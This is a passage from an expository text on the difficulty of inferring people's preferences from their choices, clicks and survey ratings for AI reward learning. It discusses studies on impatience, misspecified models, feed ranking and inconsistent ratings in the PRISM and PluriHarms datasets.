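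*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that infers a person's preferences from the route they take through a small grid of streets to find a meal, while allowing for impatience of this kind. A naive planner, who does not foresee her own impatience, sets off for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop when she gets close. A sophisticated planner expects to be tempted and takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

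In one test, Evans and colleagues gave their program data on a person who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. A model that doesn't account for impatience infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café, which is only slightly above chance. This probability rises if the program's starting assumption is that people rarely act at random. With data on only three meals, the starting assumptions affect the result about as much as the observations do.

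Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of such walks, and the highest ratings went to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. Participants had already seen two walks that suggested a preference for the café, which made temptation an easy explanation to think of. Their agreement with the program shows only that its inferences about temptation are roughly like people's.

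Impatience can also make people look indifferent to things they care about. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone with nine days to write a paper. The work is equally tedious whenever she does it, and finishing early is slightly better, so a perfectly rational person would write it on the first day or never. She puts it off. After six days, a model that allows only for random slips assigns a very high probability to finishing the paper being worth less to her than the effort, but she then writes it on the last possible day. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

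Some people do not plan far enough ahead. Someone who considers only the coming week will not revise for an exam a month away, however much she wants to pass. A system that assumes she plans over the whole month will infer that passing means little to her.

### False beliefs and missing options

A person walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes she knew it was closed must explain the trip some other way, and may infer that she likes walking. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong packet, or want one of its side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences.

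Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested whether false beliefs affect the feedback that people give to AI systems. In their randomised trial, 211 people, mostly students, helped a cartoon elf plan a route past cliffs to a cookie. Everyone had the same goal, but some read that the ground was firm and others that it was slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Participants then gave three common kinds of feedback: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a better shape, and blocking a route so that the elf had to plan again. They never saw the elf walk, so they could not find out whether their beliefs were true.

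People who read that the ground was slippery thought a fall was more likely, and people who thought so preferred routes further from the edge. The instructions' effect through this belief was −0.593 standard deviations when the pictures showed grass and −0.327 when they showed ice. The minus signs mean that people who read that the ground was firm favoured routes closer to the cliffs. Shaheen and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on the kind of feedback, so a developer could not avoid it by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. A system that took the feedback at face value could wrongly infer that people like longer routes for their own sake.

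Shaheen and colleagues randomised the instructions but not the beliefs, so the evidence that beliefs affect feedback is partly correlational. The instructions also affected feedback in ways that the measured beliefs did not explain, and some participants may just have done what they thought the instructions called for. The researchers did not train a system on the feedback, so we don't know how wrong its reward function would have been. But it would be surprising if people's beliefs about danger didn't affect the routes they recommend, and the trial gives good evidence that they do.

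A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a canteen offers cake, biscuits and fruit, but the fruit always sells out before one woman arrives. If an app treats fruit as available to her, it counts each day's choice as a rejection of fruit, and its estimate of how much she likes fruit falls without limit. The opposite mistake can be harmless. If the app omits fruit when she could have had it, it learns nothing about fruit, but under the Boltzmann model it can still learn how she ranks cake against biscuits. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) classifies such mistakes and reports that some do neither harm nor good on average.

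Long plans are easy to misread too. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A system that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A system that includes her goal but has a few details wrong might be right on only 97. If developers keep whichever system predicts better, they will keep the one that is wrong about what she wants. Steinhardt and Evans accept that examining her work closely might reveal the goal, but they doubt this is reliable.

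The data that companies hold make this worse. Many services have short records of many people, which show little about any one person's plans. Steinhardt and Evans compare them to opinion polls that question different people each time. If a candidate's support rises by two points after a speech, perhaps 2 per cent of voters switched to her, or 6 per cent switched to her and 4 per cent away. Larger polls would measure the two points more precisely but would not show which happened. A few companies follow individuals for years, but mostly online, so they may record a student reading course notes every night but not her passing the exam.

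### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human error will be perfect. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. So it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct inferences about preferences. Researchers have studied this question for inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behaviour.

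Some errors are harmless, such as using the wrong β in a Boltzmann model that is otherwise right. This only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor, so it does not change how the reward function ranks a person's possible courses of action. More generally, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) reports that the Boltzmann model is robust to at least moderate errors, while the model that assumes people always choose the best option is highly sensitive to them. But no standard model is robust to a wrong discount rate or to wrong assumptions about what the person's actions lead to.

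In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out how bad these two errors can be. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all courses of action identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. For the standard models, they prove that if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. The same holds for any error about what actions lead to.

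A tiny error in the weight a person is assumed to give the future can greatly distort what a system infers from her choices. Suppose a woman does not care whether she accepts some offer, and a system assumes that she gives tomorrow 0.90 times the weight of today. Her indifference is then consistent with the offer bringing her nothing, but also with it bringing her 90,000 units of reward today and taking away 100,000 tomorrow, since 90,000 − 0.90 × 100,000 = 0. If the system infers the second and her real weight for tomorrow is 0.91, those rewards give the offer a value of 90,000 − 91,000 = −1,000. An assistant that acted on this value would sacrifice almost anything else she wanted in order to protect her from an offer she doesn't mind. Larger sums would increase the error without limit.

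We would normally dismiss the second account as absurd. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such reward functions in advance might avoid the problem, provided we don't also rule out the true one. They prove that large errors are possible, but don't show that they are common.

They also prove that no standard model in which behaviour varies smoothly with rewards can guarantee a good answer if the person's behaviour departs even slightly from the model. This is less serious than it sounds, because the person may barely care about the difference between the options. Someone who picks tea 50.1 per cent of the time and someone who picks it 49.9 per cent of the time both care little which drink they get, but they have opposite preferences, so a tiny error about their behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking.

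Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a tiny departure from the model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on a person who is biased towards exactly the actions that the researcher happens to observe. Under an assumption that excludes such people, they prove that

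expected squared error in reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between model and behaviour

The gap is a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and *c* reflects how precisely a person's behaviour reveals her rewards. Halving the gap halves the limit on the squared error. The assumption, called strong log-concavity, implies that a person who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. That seems reasonable, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the assumption fails.

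The researchers then tested the idea on a video game in which players have to land a spacecraft on a pad. The ten players tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways, because they did not allow for gravity. The researchers tried to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. They made large errors when they assumed that the players were nearly perfect. The errors shrank steadily as the researchers adjusted the model towards the way people really played.

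Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and leave open how often log-concavity holds. The experiment partly supports this objection, because the only thing the researchers did not know was one number, the position of the pad. When a designer knows almost everything about what a person is trying to do, a roughly correct model of her mistakes may be good enough. An assistant that has to work out how someone wants to live knows far less, and the proofs do not guarantee that such a model would be good enough in that case.

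Even a perfectly accurate model of impatience can leave out what a helper most needs to know. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) describes someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1 to her, exercising −16, and the later benefits 30. She discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home, which is worth 0. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

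Her behaviour depends on how she plans. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive person joins and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she never joins. All three have the same reward function, so a system that mistakes one kind of planner for another can misjudge how much she values exercise. We also can't determine from the mathematics whether the best course for her is the one she favours before joining or the one she favours afterwards.

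Someone helping an impatient woman might want to know what she would do if she were more patient. Skalse and Abate prove that, in almost any environment, her choices do not determine the answer, even with unlimited data and a correct model of how she discounts. Suppose she gives tomorrow half the weight of today and is indifferent to some chore. The chore might have no effect on her, or it might bring 10 units of unpleasantness today and 20 units of benefit tomorrow. If she were patient, she would be indifferent in the first case and do the chore in the second, but because she is impatient, she behaves the same way in both.

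### Feeds that learn from clicks and viewing time

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on an enormous scale. A typical feed predicts which posts a user will click on, watch or reply to, and puts those posts at the top. This measures the right thing if the company only wants engagement. But if it wants to show people what they value, it has what Kleinberg and Mullainathan call an inversion problem, because it needs to know users' states of mind and its data record only their behaviour.

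They compare this to sonar. A submarine commander knows how long a sound takes to return, but she needs to know how far away an object is. To convert time to distance, she needs the physics of how temperature, pressure and salt affect the speed of sound in water. Collecting more echoes would not replace the physics. The need for a theory is easier to overlook with clicks, because a click already looks like a preference.

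Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe an audit of Facebook's News Feed. In the United States, the feed ranked posts by white users' Black friends lower than posts by their white friends, and did the reverse for Black users. In India, it ranked posts by Hindu users' Muslim friends lower. The pattern remained after the auditors allowed for how interested users were in the posts. When asked directly, users said they valued posts from both groups of friends about equally.

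The likely explanation is that people scroll quickly and favour their own group without meaning to, and the feed learns this habit. Two further findings support this. Facebook's friend-suggestion tool, which learns from more deliberate decisions, did not show the same pattern, and people in a laboratory version of the task became more biased when they had less time. People may instead have given the auditors the answer they thought they ought to give, but that would not easily explain the effect of time pressure.

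Designers can infer what people want from clicks when they understand how a particular habit affects clicking. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page, even when better ones are lower down. Researchers measured this habit by tracking people's eyes, and search engines improved their rankings by allowing for it, without needing a full theory of what people want.

#### Users who try to train their own feed

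A user who knows that her feed learns from her could try to teach it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses how hard this is. In its model, the user decides rationally whether to open each item, but impulse determines how long she stays. The system's objective is to keep her there as long as possible. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Once the songs start, she listens for a long time, so the system's objective favours continuing to play them.

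She can refuse to play the singer's songs, but then she has to give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later. Let r(calm) and r(singer) be how rewarding she finds each kind of music, all things considered. If so many other listeners really do want the singer that the system plays those songs by default, refusing is worthwhile only if

number of recommendations she looks ahead > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

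If calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer 5, she needs to look more than two recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 8, she needs to look more than five ahead, and at 9 more than ten. So steering becomes harder as the tempting option gets closer in value to the one she wants. A user who does not look far enough ahead plays whatever the system offers, and her choices then look like evidence that the system was right to offer it.

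A button that only registers a lack of interest, and takes a little effort to press, would make this easier. Suppose the singer is worth 8 to her, the singer's songs hold her attention twice as long as calm music, and the effort of pressing the button is a loss of 0.5 to her. By Shirali's formula, she needs to look only 3.25 recommendations ahead instead of five. These figures depend on a model in which users know exactly what they enjoy and the system knows how users behave. Shirali did not test the model on real users, so it is better evidence of the source of the difficulty than of its size.

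#### Comparing what people click with what they say they want

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, compared what Americans aged 18 to 24 engaged with and what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react to them as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to how much of each they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but did not engage more with reliable sources than with unreliable ones.

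In a later interview, each participant designed a feed from 15 posts for one of three invented users. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by how much engagement they had originally attracted on Facebook. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random feeds did, by 0.669 standard deviations, so ranking the posts at random would have matched the participants' designs better than ranking them by engagement. Participants also put more trustworthy sources at the top.

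This is a small study, and the final analysis included only 20 of the 48 people who started. Kim and colleagues excluded four who showed no gap between their clicks and their coins, because they wanted to learn how people explain the gap. We therefore cannot use the study to estimate how common such gaps are. In the interviews, participants were also designing a feed for somebody else, and the engagement came from other people, so the result may partly reflect the difference between what people enjoy and what they think others ought to read.

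One participant reported once liking a post about a conspiracy theory and then receiving a flood of similar posts. This resembles the chocolate bar example, except that the feed responds to each click by showing more of the same. An early mistake about what someone wants therefore also changes the choices from which the feed later learns.

### Why choices are still good evidence

Choices are still useful evidence of what people want, and we shouldn't ignore them in favour of what people say. Kim and colleagues gave participants their coins for free, so anyone who wanted to look well informed could give them all to science posts. A shopper who buys an apple gives up money she could have spent on chocolate, so she has more reason to think about what she wants, and less reason to pretend, than if she were only stating a preference.

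Habits can also be good evidence. Kleinberg and Mullainathan say they struggled to think of cases in which behaviour transparently reflects what is in someone's mind, but they accept that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones when people have had plenty of practice in predictable surroundings. A commuter who has driven to work a thousand times may be unable to explain her route, yet we could learn a lot about her preferences from it.

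When people's choices conflict, what they give up for each one also helps us decide which to trust. The sophisticated planner spends extra time walking the long way round to avoid the doughnut shop. Unless she likes walking or is mistaken about the streets, she would have little reason to do this if she were happy to eat doughnuts. Her detour is therefore evidence of a reflective preference, and we can get it without asking her. Pressing Shirali's button is similar evidence, because someone who wanted more of the singer would have no reason to press it.

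Someone who pays a high price for something wanted it strongly at the time, but she may wish she didn't want it. Smokers spend a great deal on cigarettes, and most of them say they would like to stop. Clicks are much weaker evidence of a strong want than purchases are, because clicking takes almost no money or effort. Watching videos for an hour takes more time, but the viewer may never have decided to watch for that long. She may only have decided, again and again, to watch one more short video.

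## When ratings and survey answers do not reflect settled preferences

Asking people what they want avoids some of the guesswork of interpreting clicks and purchases. But many people answer a question even if they had no view on it beforehand. In that case we cannot say how far the answer is from their underlying preference, because they may not have one.

### How people arrive at an answer

To answer a question, people have to understand it, recall a view or work one out, and fit that view to the answers on offer. This simplifies the account in Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski's *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). Each step can go wrong, as we can see in people's ratings of chatbots. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, who talked to 21 language models about subjects of their choice and scored each reply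 on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

A rater may misread the reply, or interpret a word such as "helpful" differently from other raters. One person gave 91 out of 100 to a chatbot reply that only repeated what she had typed. A rater may also have no existing view to recall. Few people have thought about how a machine should respond to "Hello", but raters still have to choose a score on the slider.

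Even someone with a clear view has to decide where on the slider it belongs. Kirk and colleagues imagine one person whose scores are nearly all high and another whose scores are nearly all low. The low scorer may rate more harshly, or the chatbots may serve her worse. They say they cannot tell which from their data. Rescaling everyone's scores to the same average would correct for harshness, but it would also erase any sign that the chatbots served her worse.

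### Answers from people who have no opinion

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published an analysis of interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 stayed on the same side from one interview to the next, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Converse concluded that many respondents had no real opinion. Researchers call the answers such people give non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the pattern of answers changes greatly when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

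We can explain the 13 in 20 in at least two ways. Perhaps six people have fixed opinions and the other 14 choose between the two answers at random, with equal odds, so that seven of them give the same answer twice by chance. Or perhaps all 20 lean towards one answer and each gives it 77 per cent of the time. In 1975 Christopher Achen argued for something closer to the second explanation, blaming most of the instability on vague questions.

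The explanations are hard to tell apart. With yes-or-no answers, both predict that 47.5 per cent of people will give the same answer in all three of three interviews. Over four interviews they predict 39 and 36 per cent, so a researcher would need a large sample to see the difference. The difference matters for learning what these people want, because averaging many answers from each person will reveal their leanings if everyone has one, but if 14 of them are tossing coins, more answers will only confirm that those 14 have no leaning.

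### Preferences that people construct while answering

Someone without a ready-made view may still care about the question. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever the question draws their attention to. To explain how this might work, the political scientist John Zaller proposed that a person has many considerations that bear on an issue, and that her answer depends on which of them come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues adopt his account.

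Suppose a woman has ten considerations about whether chatbots should give political opinions, six in favour and four against. Each time we ask her, she thinks of three at random and goes with the majority, so she will say yes two times in three. If we ask her twice, her answers will conflict 44 per cent of the time, even though her considerations have not changed. This is random error, and we could remove it by asking her many times and averaging her answers.

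Now suppose the wording of the question always reminds her of one particular objection, leaving the other two considerations to chance. She will then say yes only 42 per cent of the time. If we kept asking with the same wording, we would become confident that she was against the idea.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated a framing effect in 1981 by asking people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read about the results in terms of lives saved, and 72 per cent chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22 per cent chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

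The method of asking can also reverse a preference. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94.

In one study, people often chose the safer of two bets but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. Of the 173 participants, 127 did this for every pair in which they chose the safer bet. The opposite reversal was much less common, so random error cannot explain the pattern. One explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds.

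Many AI developers have raters pick the better of two answers, while Kirk and colleagues collected scores and converted them into comparisons. If preference reversals occur here too, those comparisons may differ from the choices the same raters would have made directly.

Surveys that try to put a price on nature have a related problem. In a 1993 study by William Desvousges and colleagues, people said how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from dying in ponds of waste oil. Separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds were at risk, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Taken literally, a bird was worth 4 cents to people who read about 2,000 birds, and less than a twentieth of a cent to people who read about 200,000.

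Economists call this scope insensitivity. It suggests that people were expressing concern about birds rather than reporting how much they valued each one. But the questionnaire described the deaths as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population, so respondents might reasonably have regarded all three losses as small. Either way, we cannot scale the answers to estimate what people would pay to save a different number of birds.

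### Contradictory ratings in AI training data

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar instability in two collections of ratings, Kirk and colleagues' PRISM data and the data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). *PluriHarms* had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used software that measures how similar two texts are to search for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 such pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent).

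These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, the chatbot's replies were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In most of the others, the rater had typed the same thing twice and received different replies, so she may have liked one more. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs contain requests that Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say deserve different scores, such as a description of cruelty to a cat and a more graphic version.

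An appendix to Ghafouri and colleagues' paper gives a much higher figure for PRISM at the same thresholds, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55 per cent). They do not explain the discrepancy. Kirk and colleagues count 42,306 pairs of rival replies to the same opening message. These probably make up most of the 43,933, and the raters' task was to score rival replies differently.

The best evidence of instability comes from three pairs of PluriHarms requests that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent in meaning. Raters scored the two requests in a pair more than 15 points apart 29 per cent of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17 per cent of the time.

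| Subject of both requests | Average harm ratings | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the request about apps, many individuals contradicted themselves, but the average hardly moved because their errors went in both directions and cancelled out. For the reactor request, one person rated the two wordings 100 and 0, and one wording scored 15 points lower on average. Recruiting more raters would not remove that gap.

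The gap is an error only if the requests really are equivalent, and a single researcher decided that they were. One version is a request for a way to increase a reactor's reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The other is for a plan to maximise its power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. Both are dangerous, but a rater could sensibly find the version about alarms more reckless. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey on rewording, in which two of only 15 participants (about 13 per cent) were inconsistent.

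### The 44 repeated items

Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the PRISM pairs to those with the same message, reply and chatbot. This left 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average gap of 35. They sorted these pairs by criteria including the kind of content, whether the reply was clearly good or bad, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it.

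| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as misreading | 4 | A reply that repeated the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

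The 57 per cent rate of non-attitudes applies only to cases selected because their scores differed by at least 15 points, not to ratings in general. Kirk and colleagues had already examined repeated items in PRISM without selecting for disagreement, and most people who rated the same reply twice gave it nearly the same score. Their set also happened to contain 44 cases, mostly identical replies from closely related models. The median gap between a person's scores was 1 point, the mean was 5.8, and three quarters of the gaps were no more than about 6.

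The cases may not show instability over time either. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from different occasions, but some of the 44 gaps may come from people scoring identical replies within seconds of each other. After the opening message in each conversation, PRISM gave raters two replies from the same chatbot to score together, and a chatbot will sometimes produce the same words twice. Someone who gives one of two identical replies 100 and the other 50 might be using the sliders to mark one as better, because she assumes one must be.

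#### Could the raters just have been careless?

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the PluriHarms data exclude people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters scored clear requests sensibly. They argue that carelessness should affect clear requests as well as reworded ones. They add that in PRISM the type of inconsistency depended on the content, and that all 18 inconsistencies on generic content, such as greetings, were non-attitudes.

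The PRISM part of this reply is weak. The researchers considered the type of content when they classified each case, and they treated greetings as something nobody could plausibly have a preference about. The link between greetings and non-attitudes is therefore largely a product of their method.

The evidence from PluriHarms is stronger. Attention checks can miss a momentary lapse, and lapses probably explain some of the 5 per cent of people who scored two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs more than 30 points apart. But lapses are unlikely to explain why the figure was over 20 per cent for the other two pairs. If a rater scores one request attentively and the other at random, a gap of more than 30 points is more likely when the attentive score is near zero than when it is near the middle of the scale. So if lapses were the main cause, the Goldman Sachs pair should have had at least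 as many large gaps as the pair about apps. Many raters seem to have been unsure how harmful the less clear-cut requests were.

#### Could a better model of noise solve the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to the idea of fixing this problem by replacing the Boltzmann model with a more realistic model of noise. But they argue that the errors are systematic and depend on things like wording and task design, so a noise model would have to represent those influences explicitly. For the reactor requests, it would have to include how much each wording raises or lowers the average score. If a rater has no preference between two greetings, a good model could give her scores no weight, but it could not recover a preference from them.

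### Do inconsistent raters judge harm differently?

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters in PluriHarms tended to give lower harm scores. The more consistent half of raters gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation across raters between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If inconsistent raters differed only in having more random error, their average scores should be about the same as everyone else's. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that treating all raters alike gives unstable, permissive judgements as much weight as consistent ones.

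This depends on what they mean by inconsistency. They had three language models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme and divided it by how much her scores varied in random groups of the same size:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance in random groups

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as they would within a random group of requests. Most raters averaged below 1.

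But scores within a theme should vary, because Li and colleagues started from requests that a language model had written at 11 levels of harm, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful. A rater who gives 95 to every request that mentions self-harm, including one from someone trying to prevent it, will have a very low ratio, while a rater who carefully distinguishes between these requests will have a higher one. So the correlation may arise partly because people who draw fewer distinctions also see more harm.

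The scale could also produce some of the correlation, because a rater whose scores are near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by each rater's own variance reduces this effect but does not remove it. For example, two raters might agree about ten requests, five of which are about violence. The lenient rater scores the violent requests 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and the others 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. The strict rater adds 30 points to every score but cannot go above 100, so she gives the violent requests 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100. The variance of the violent scores divided by the variance of all ten scores is 0.27 for the lenient rater and 0.12 for the strict rater. The strict rater looks more than twice as consistent, although both rank the requests in the same order apart from her three ties at 100.

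Lenient raters would have the same advantage on mild themes, where their scores would cluster near zero. The overall effect therefore depends on the mix of themes, and Ghafouri and colleagues do not report a test that rules this effect out. The 13.2-point gap is real, but it does not show that lenient raters' preferences are less genuine.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests, but the correct figure is probably closer to 11 per cent. To simulate a small project, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each of 150 requests was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. According to their appendix, 17 verdicts (11.3 per cent) changed when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 changed when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published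 figure seems to come from adding these two counts, which gives 28 out of 150.

Some verdicts would have changed even if Ghafouri and colleagues had removed half the raters at random. Li and colleagues had deliberately favoured borderline requests, aiming to take 64 per cent of all requests from the three middle levels of harm. A slightly different panel can easily change the verdict on a borderline request. Ghafouri and colleagues do not say how many verdicts would have changed if half the raters had been removed at random. They also leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

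### People whose moral choices change over time

Only repeated questions over a longer period can show whether people's preferences are stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including the number of children who depended on the patient, years on the waiting list, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session contained 60 choices, and sessions were about two days apart. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

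Six of the choices appeared twice in every session. To make the repeats harder to recognise, the researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched which patient was on the left. On average, people departed from their most common answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the choice. Their answers were most stable when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

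Twenty per cent is more instability than it sounds. If someone gives her less common answer 20 per cent of the time, any two of her answers have a 32 per cent chance of conflicting. A person who tossed a coin each time would average about 34 per cent on this measure, rather than 50 per cent, because after six tosses one side is usually ahead by luck.

People changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that the two patients were close in priority, and when they considered more features. Keswani and colleagues infer that the changes are not just random noise. But noise would also produce the first pattern, because under the Boltzmann model, someone whose preferences never change still switches more often between options she values almost equally.

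Keswani and colleagues found better evidence that people really changed how they weighed the features. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session. The models agreed less the further apart in time the sessions were, though the correlation was only −0.12. They also divided people into four groups, according to whether their repeated answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. In the largest group, of 153 people, both were less stable. For this group, in three tests out of four, a model trained on one session predicted later choices less accurately as the time between them grew. If the instability had been pure noise, the predictions would have been equally bad however much time had passed.

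Other results from this group are less informative. Keswani and colleagues report that the weights its members gave to the features shifted more and more as the study went on. But their measure adds each session's shift to the previous total, so it could only go up. Sixty choices are also few for estimating the weights of eight features. If someone chooses erratically, her estimated weights will change between sessions even if what she cares about stays the same.

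This instability limits how well an AI system can predict people. Models that were each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in this group than among the 147 people whose answers and models were both stable. If the errors come from noise, collecting more choices from each person should help a system learn that person's preferences, though it still could not predict every answer. Older choices may be misleading, however, if the errors come from real changes in preferences.

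### Telling a change of mind from noise

A researcher can learn a lot from *when* people contradict themselves. Suppose we ask a woman to choose between the same patients twice in each of several sessions. She might have a fixed preference but choose noisily, picking one patient 80 per cent of the time. Her choice might depend on her mood, so that she picks that patient 90 per cent of the time on some days and 30 per cent on others. Or she might change her mind halfway through the sessions, and go from picking that patient 80 per cent of the time to 20 per cent.

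| Explanation | Conflict within a session | Conflict between neighbouring sessions | Conflict between early and late sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Daily mood | 30% | 48% | 48% |
| Change of mind | 32% | 32%, except across the change | 68% |

Converse used similar reasoning about a survey question on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers four years apart matched about as well as their answers two years apart. If their opinions had been changing gradually, the answers four years apart should have matched less well.

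Keswani and colleagues had the data for this comparison, because they presented each repeated choice twice per session. But they report a single figure that combines contradictions within sessions and between them. Separating the two would show how much of the 6 to 20 per cent occurred within a single session of about 22 minutes.

Timing can show that an answer has changed permanently, but not whether the change reflects better judgement. Over the sessions, the people with the most stable answers relied increasingly on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been tired and looking for a short cut, in which case Keswani and colleagues would want an AI system to disregard the change. Or they may have worked out what they cared about by making dozens of decisions, in which case the system should learn from their later choices. Both explanations predict the same choices, so we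 need a normative assumption about which changes to respect.

Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices. This would help, but the reasons people give can be inaccurate. When participants scored how much each feature had influenced them, those with the most stable answers tended to report being influenced by more features than their choices reflected.

We could also show people their own contradictions. Suppose that on Monday a woman gave the kidney to a parent of three, and on Friday she gave it to someone who had waited longer. If she says Friday's choice was right and can explain what she overlooked on Monday, we have some reason to treat Friday's choice as her reflective preference. If she thinks carefully and still can't decide, she may not have a settled preference between these patients, even if she cares a lot about who gets the kidney.

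## How words can fail to convey values

Suppose a woman asks an AI system for honest feedback on her short stories. Her request could mislead the system in four ways. She may want praise without realising it. She may know she wants praise but ask for honesty because it sounds better. She may want comments that are accurate but kind, while the system takes "honest" to mean blunt. Or the system may interpret her request correctly for her stories but wrongly apply it to the speech she has written for her father's funeral.

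Words convey a value only if four steps go right: the speaker recognises the value, she chooses to disclose it, the listener understands what she means, and the listener applies it correctly to a new case. If each step went right 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would go right only 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴). Asking her again tomorrow would not help much, because whatever made her misjudge herself or choose a flattering word today will probably still affect her answer. This also assumes that she has a value to convey, and some people answer without having an opinion.

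### Reasons that played no part in the choice

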